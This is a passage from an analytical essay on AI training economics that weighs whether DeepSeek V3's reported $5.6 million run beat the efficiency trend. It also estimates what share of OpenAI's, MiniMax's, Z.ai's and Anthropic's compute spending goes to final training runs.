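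Amodei has some support from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's article on R1 compared V3 with models from the leading American laboratories and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. At a trend of fourfold a year, six months amounts to a factor of 2. The estimate is also a judgement, but its writer has no competing product to defend.

### The case that V3 was a real advance

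Many people who read DeepSeek's report in December 2024 thought V3's training was remarkably efficient. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, wrote that V3 looked stronger than Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, despite using about one-eleventh of the compute. Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, for under $6 million. Interconnects called V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison" with its peers, but warned that the cost of the final training run is a poor guide to what such a model costs to develop.

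The comparison with Llama is the best evidence for this view, because both companies published their numbers. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times DeepSeek's 2.788 million. The models were trained on similar amounts of text, and Meta released Llama 3.1 only five months before V3. A fourfold yearly trend would reduce costs by a factor of 1.8 in that time. When DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 61.6 to 49.0 on a mathematics test. Llama kept a lead on some tests of reading comprehension and common sense, but V3 was still far ahead of the trend by this comparison.

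The Llama figures also confirm that DeepSeek's saving came from needing much less computation to train a model that was at least as good. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 does, which accounts for the whole difference in GPU-hours. Both companies' chips averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training, so DeepSeek did not get more computation out of each chip than Meta did.

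But this does not show that DeepSeek was ahead of Anthropic. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* quotes Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, as saying that V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10 times less compute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a compute figure that could support this. Epoch AI's later estimate for Sonnet gives a similar ratio of 11, but this is weak support for his claim, because both the estimate and the ratio are too high if Anthropic's methods were unusually efficient.

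*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) says that DeepSeek matched the leading closed models at "only a fraction of their training costs". This is true even if the fraction is a quarter. Epoch AI's article on spending says that V3 matched or outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, but that this was one more example of a long-running trend and not "highly unusual".

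Another objection is that V3 may have been trained partly on the output of competitors' models. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, and Amodei took no position on such reports. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on thin evidence, that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold. If DeepSeek did this on a large scale, part of its saving depended on money that others had already spent. This would not explain the whole saving, since Epoch AI expects V3's main architectural improvements to help much larger models too, which training on another model's output generally does not.

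The two readings differ less than they seem to. Amodei praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations", and Patel and colleagues, who also believed in a fourfold trend, wrote that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and ability. Costs fall because of advances like this one, so DeepSeek could have made a real advance without beating the trend. Knowing whether it was ahead of Anthropic would require the cost of an Anthropic model of similar ability from late 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, comes closest, but it was a stronger model, and its cost of a "few tens of millions of dollars" may include pretraining from early 2024.

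## What does the cost of a final training run leave out?

In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay in which Amodei gave his figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commenter asked how models costing $10 million to $100 million could fit with the enormous revenue that investors expected Nvidia to earn. The same question applies to the money that AI companies raise. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing to sell shares in October 2026, that the company had raised $141.1 billion by then, enough to pay for more than 4,000 training runs at $30 million each.

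Amodei wrote in the essay that AI companies have many more chips than they use to train their best-known models. They use the rest to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes for larger models that are not ready or that needed more than one attempt. Research and development compute means all the computing a company uses to create models, including experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs. It excludes inference, which is running finished models for users.

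### Final runs and research at three companies

The best-known measurement is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports on documents OpenAI shared with investors that September, which put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and, with training included, brings research and development compute to $5 billion.

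Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025 cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. Most of this was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. By the same estimate, GPT-4o, a closer counterpart to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, that costs $14–70 million, or about 0.3–1.4% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending.

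The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year assumption is a guess. The final runs made up 8% of the total if OpenAI was spreading its research cost over three years, and 12% if over one year, neither of which changes the conclusion much.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their spending on research and development compute. This allowed Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, to repeat the exercise for Epoch AI:

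| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for computing some months before a release. They estimated the FLOP in each final run and converted them into dollars, using the same range of rental prices as for GPT-4.5 and a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to see how much the result varied. By this estimate, all of MiniMax's final runs for a year cost about as much as Anthropic may have spent on one Sonnet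 model.

The companies reported the totals, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. If utilization was higher than they assumed, those runs cost less and made up a smaller share of the total. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from outside suppliers, so including any research on its own machines would further lower the share spent on final runs.

These figures are also shares of money, and the final runs' shares of FLOP are probably larger. Denain and Wu point out that research chips spend more time idle because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. If OpenAI's other work had half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%.

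### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's own spending became public with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. The table compares the spending on compute and infrastructure with a $30 million training run:

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | $30 million as a share |
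|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | 6.9% |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | 1.2% |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | 0.4% |
| July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion | 0.3% |

The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at fourfold a year. The figure for the latest quarter comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing. The 2024 figure of about $2.4 billion is less exact because it is inferred from the 2025 figure. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the $7.33 billion for 2025 was "roughly triple" the year before.

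The 2024 row applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Amodei's dates place its training early in that year. Even if the model cost $90 million, that would be less than 4% of the year's bill. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the nearest quarter is the first of 2025, when Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. Revenue was $376 million, so the computing bill was about $940 million, and a $30 million run would be about 3% of it. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $30 million on computing every seven hours.

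These totals include the cost of serving customers, so the shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's ratios for the other three companies. The shares also count one training run, whereas Epoch AI counted the final runs of every model a company released in a year. Anthropic's headline measure, which it calls compute efficiency, also includes serving costs, because it divides revenue by the whole compute bill (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

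Before the filing, Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate Anthropic's spending on research and on serving customers separately, but only for 2025. It put research and development compute at $4.1 billion and inference, the compute used to serve customers, at $2.7 billion. It inferred the second figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. The split is approximate, since the two figures total $6.8 billion, about half a billion less than the filing shows, but it suggests that around 60% of the bill went towards creating models.

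In 2024 the proportion was probably higher, because Anthropic had few customers to serve. Parekh gives its revenue that year as $386 million. If serving users, including those who paid nothing, cost twice that, almost $1.7 billion would still be left for research and development, and a $30 million run would be 1.8% of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final run was therefore probably between 1% and 2% of the year's research and development compute if it cost $30 million, and around 5% at most if it cost $90 million. This is similar to GPT-4o's share at OpenAI.

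Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Almazora, so $5.3 billion went on staff and everything else besides computing. Sacra puts the company's future purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. This money pays for future research and serving customers as well as training, so a company whose models cost tens of millions of dollars each can need to raise tens of billions.

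### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

DeepSeek's $5.576 million also covers only a final run, and the company did not rent its servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and guessed they cost about $1 billion. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different from US AI labs".

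Amodei acknowledged that the number of chips DeepSeek had is uncertain. He had earlier spoken of 50,000 H100s, but corrected this in a footnote. According to SemiAnalysis, the total was a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H20 is less efficient for training, but Nvidia could still sell it to China. The mixture is also disputed. The US had banned exports of H100s to China since their release, so Amodei reasoned that DeepSeek could have obtained them only by smuggling. Nvidia, however, had described DeepSeek's advances as "fully export control compliant".

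If the count of 50,000 chips is right, V3's reported pretraining hours, spread over 55 days, kept only about 4% of the fleet, or 2,000 chips, running at a time. V3's final run used 0.6% of the 438 million GPU-hours the fleet could supply in a year, a much smaller share than at MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek also trained other models and served users, which would explain some of the difference, but the low share could also mean the count is too high.

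Amodei's comparison of total spending needs an adjustment, because the $1 billion is the purchase price of chips that last several years. Renting 50,000 of them for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, and Anthropic's compute bill for 2024 was almost three times that. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, since H20s should rent for less than H100s. Amodei's claim is therefore reasonable for his own company if three times as much does not count as vastly different.

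Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and gave xAI's Colossus, a single cluster, as an example. His guess fits OpenAI, which used several clusters, less well. OpenAI's estimated $6.8 billion for research, training and inference in 2024 is nearly eight times the rental value of DeepSeek's reported fleet. The ratio is similar when measured by electrical power. OpenAI was using 0.6 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough for about 430,000 H100s, or between eight and nine times DeepSeek's 50,000 chips.

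Amodei expected the export restrictions to widen the gap greatly with the next generation of chips, and American spending has risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

DeepSeek's low figure for V3 is therefore weak evidence of how many chips an AI company needs. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that commentators were wrong to treat DeepSeek as proof that developing and serving advanced AI does not require huge numbers of chips.

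### What a follower would pay

The cost of a final run is still informative. Much of a leading company's research budget goes on finding out which ideas work, and a competitor that already knows can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that a competitor can also study how a leading model behaves or train on its output. Even knowing that something is possible can help a company decide where to focus. For such a competitor, the cost of the final run may be closer to the cost of catching up than the leader's whole budget is.

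If this is right, followers should devote a larger share of their research and development compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share was 22.6% and OpenAI's was 9.6%, which fits the prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which is some evidence of how MiniMax might have saved on research. Z.ai's 12.3% is too close to OpenAI's share to support the argument. One of Z.ai's later models often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

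MiniMax's result is also fragile. Much of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that the model's final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo, but it shows that the difference from OpenAI could be small. Denain and Wu consider their three cases inconclusive.

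The shares may not be the best test, because a follower that saves money on exploration could spend it on its own research, and its share would then look like a leader's. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI did on research and development compute, as one would expect if following is cheap. But their models were also behind the frontier, so part of the saving may reflect a less ambitious goal.

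Even a follower spends much more on computing than the final run costs. MiniMax spent more than four times as much on research and development compute as on final runs, and Z.ai about eight times as much. At those ratios, a company producing a model with a $30 million final run would need a computing budget of roughly $130 million to $240 million, compared with about $310 million at OpenAI's ratio.
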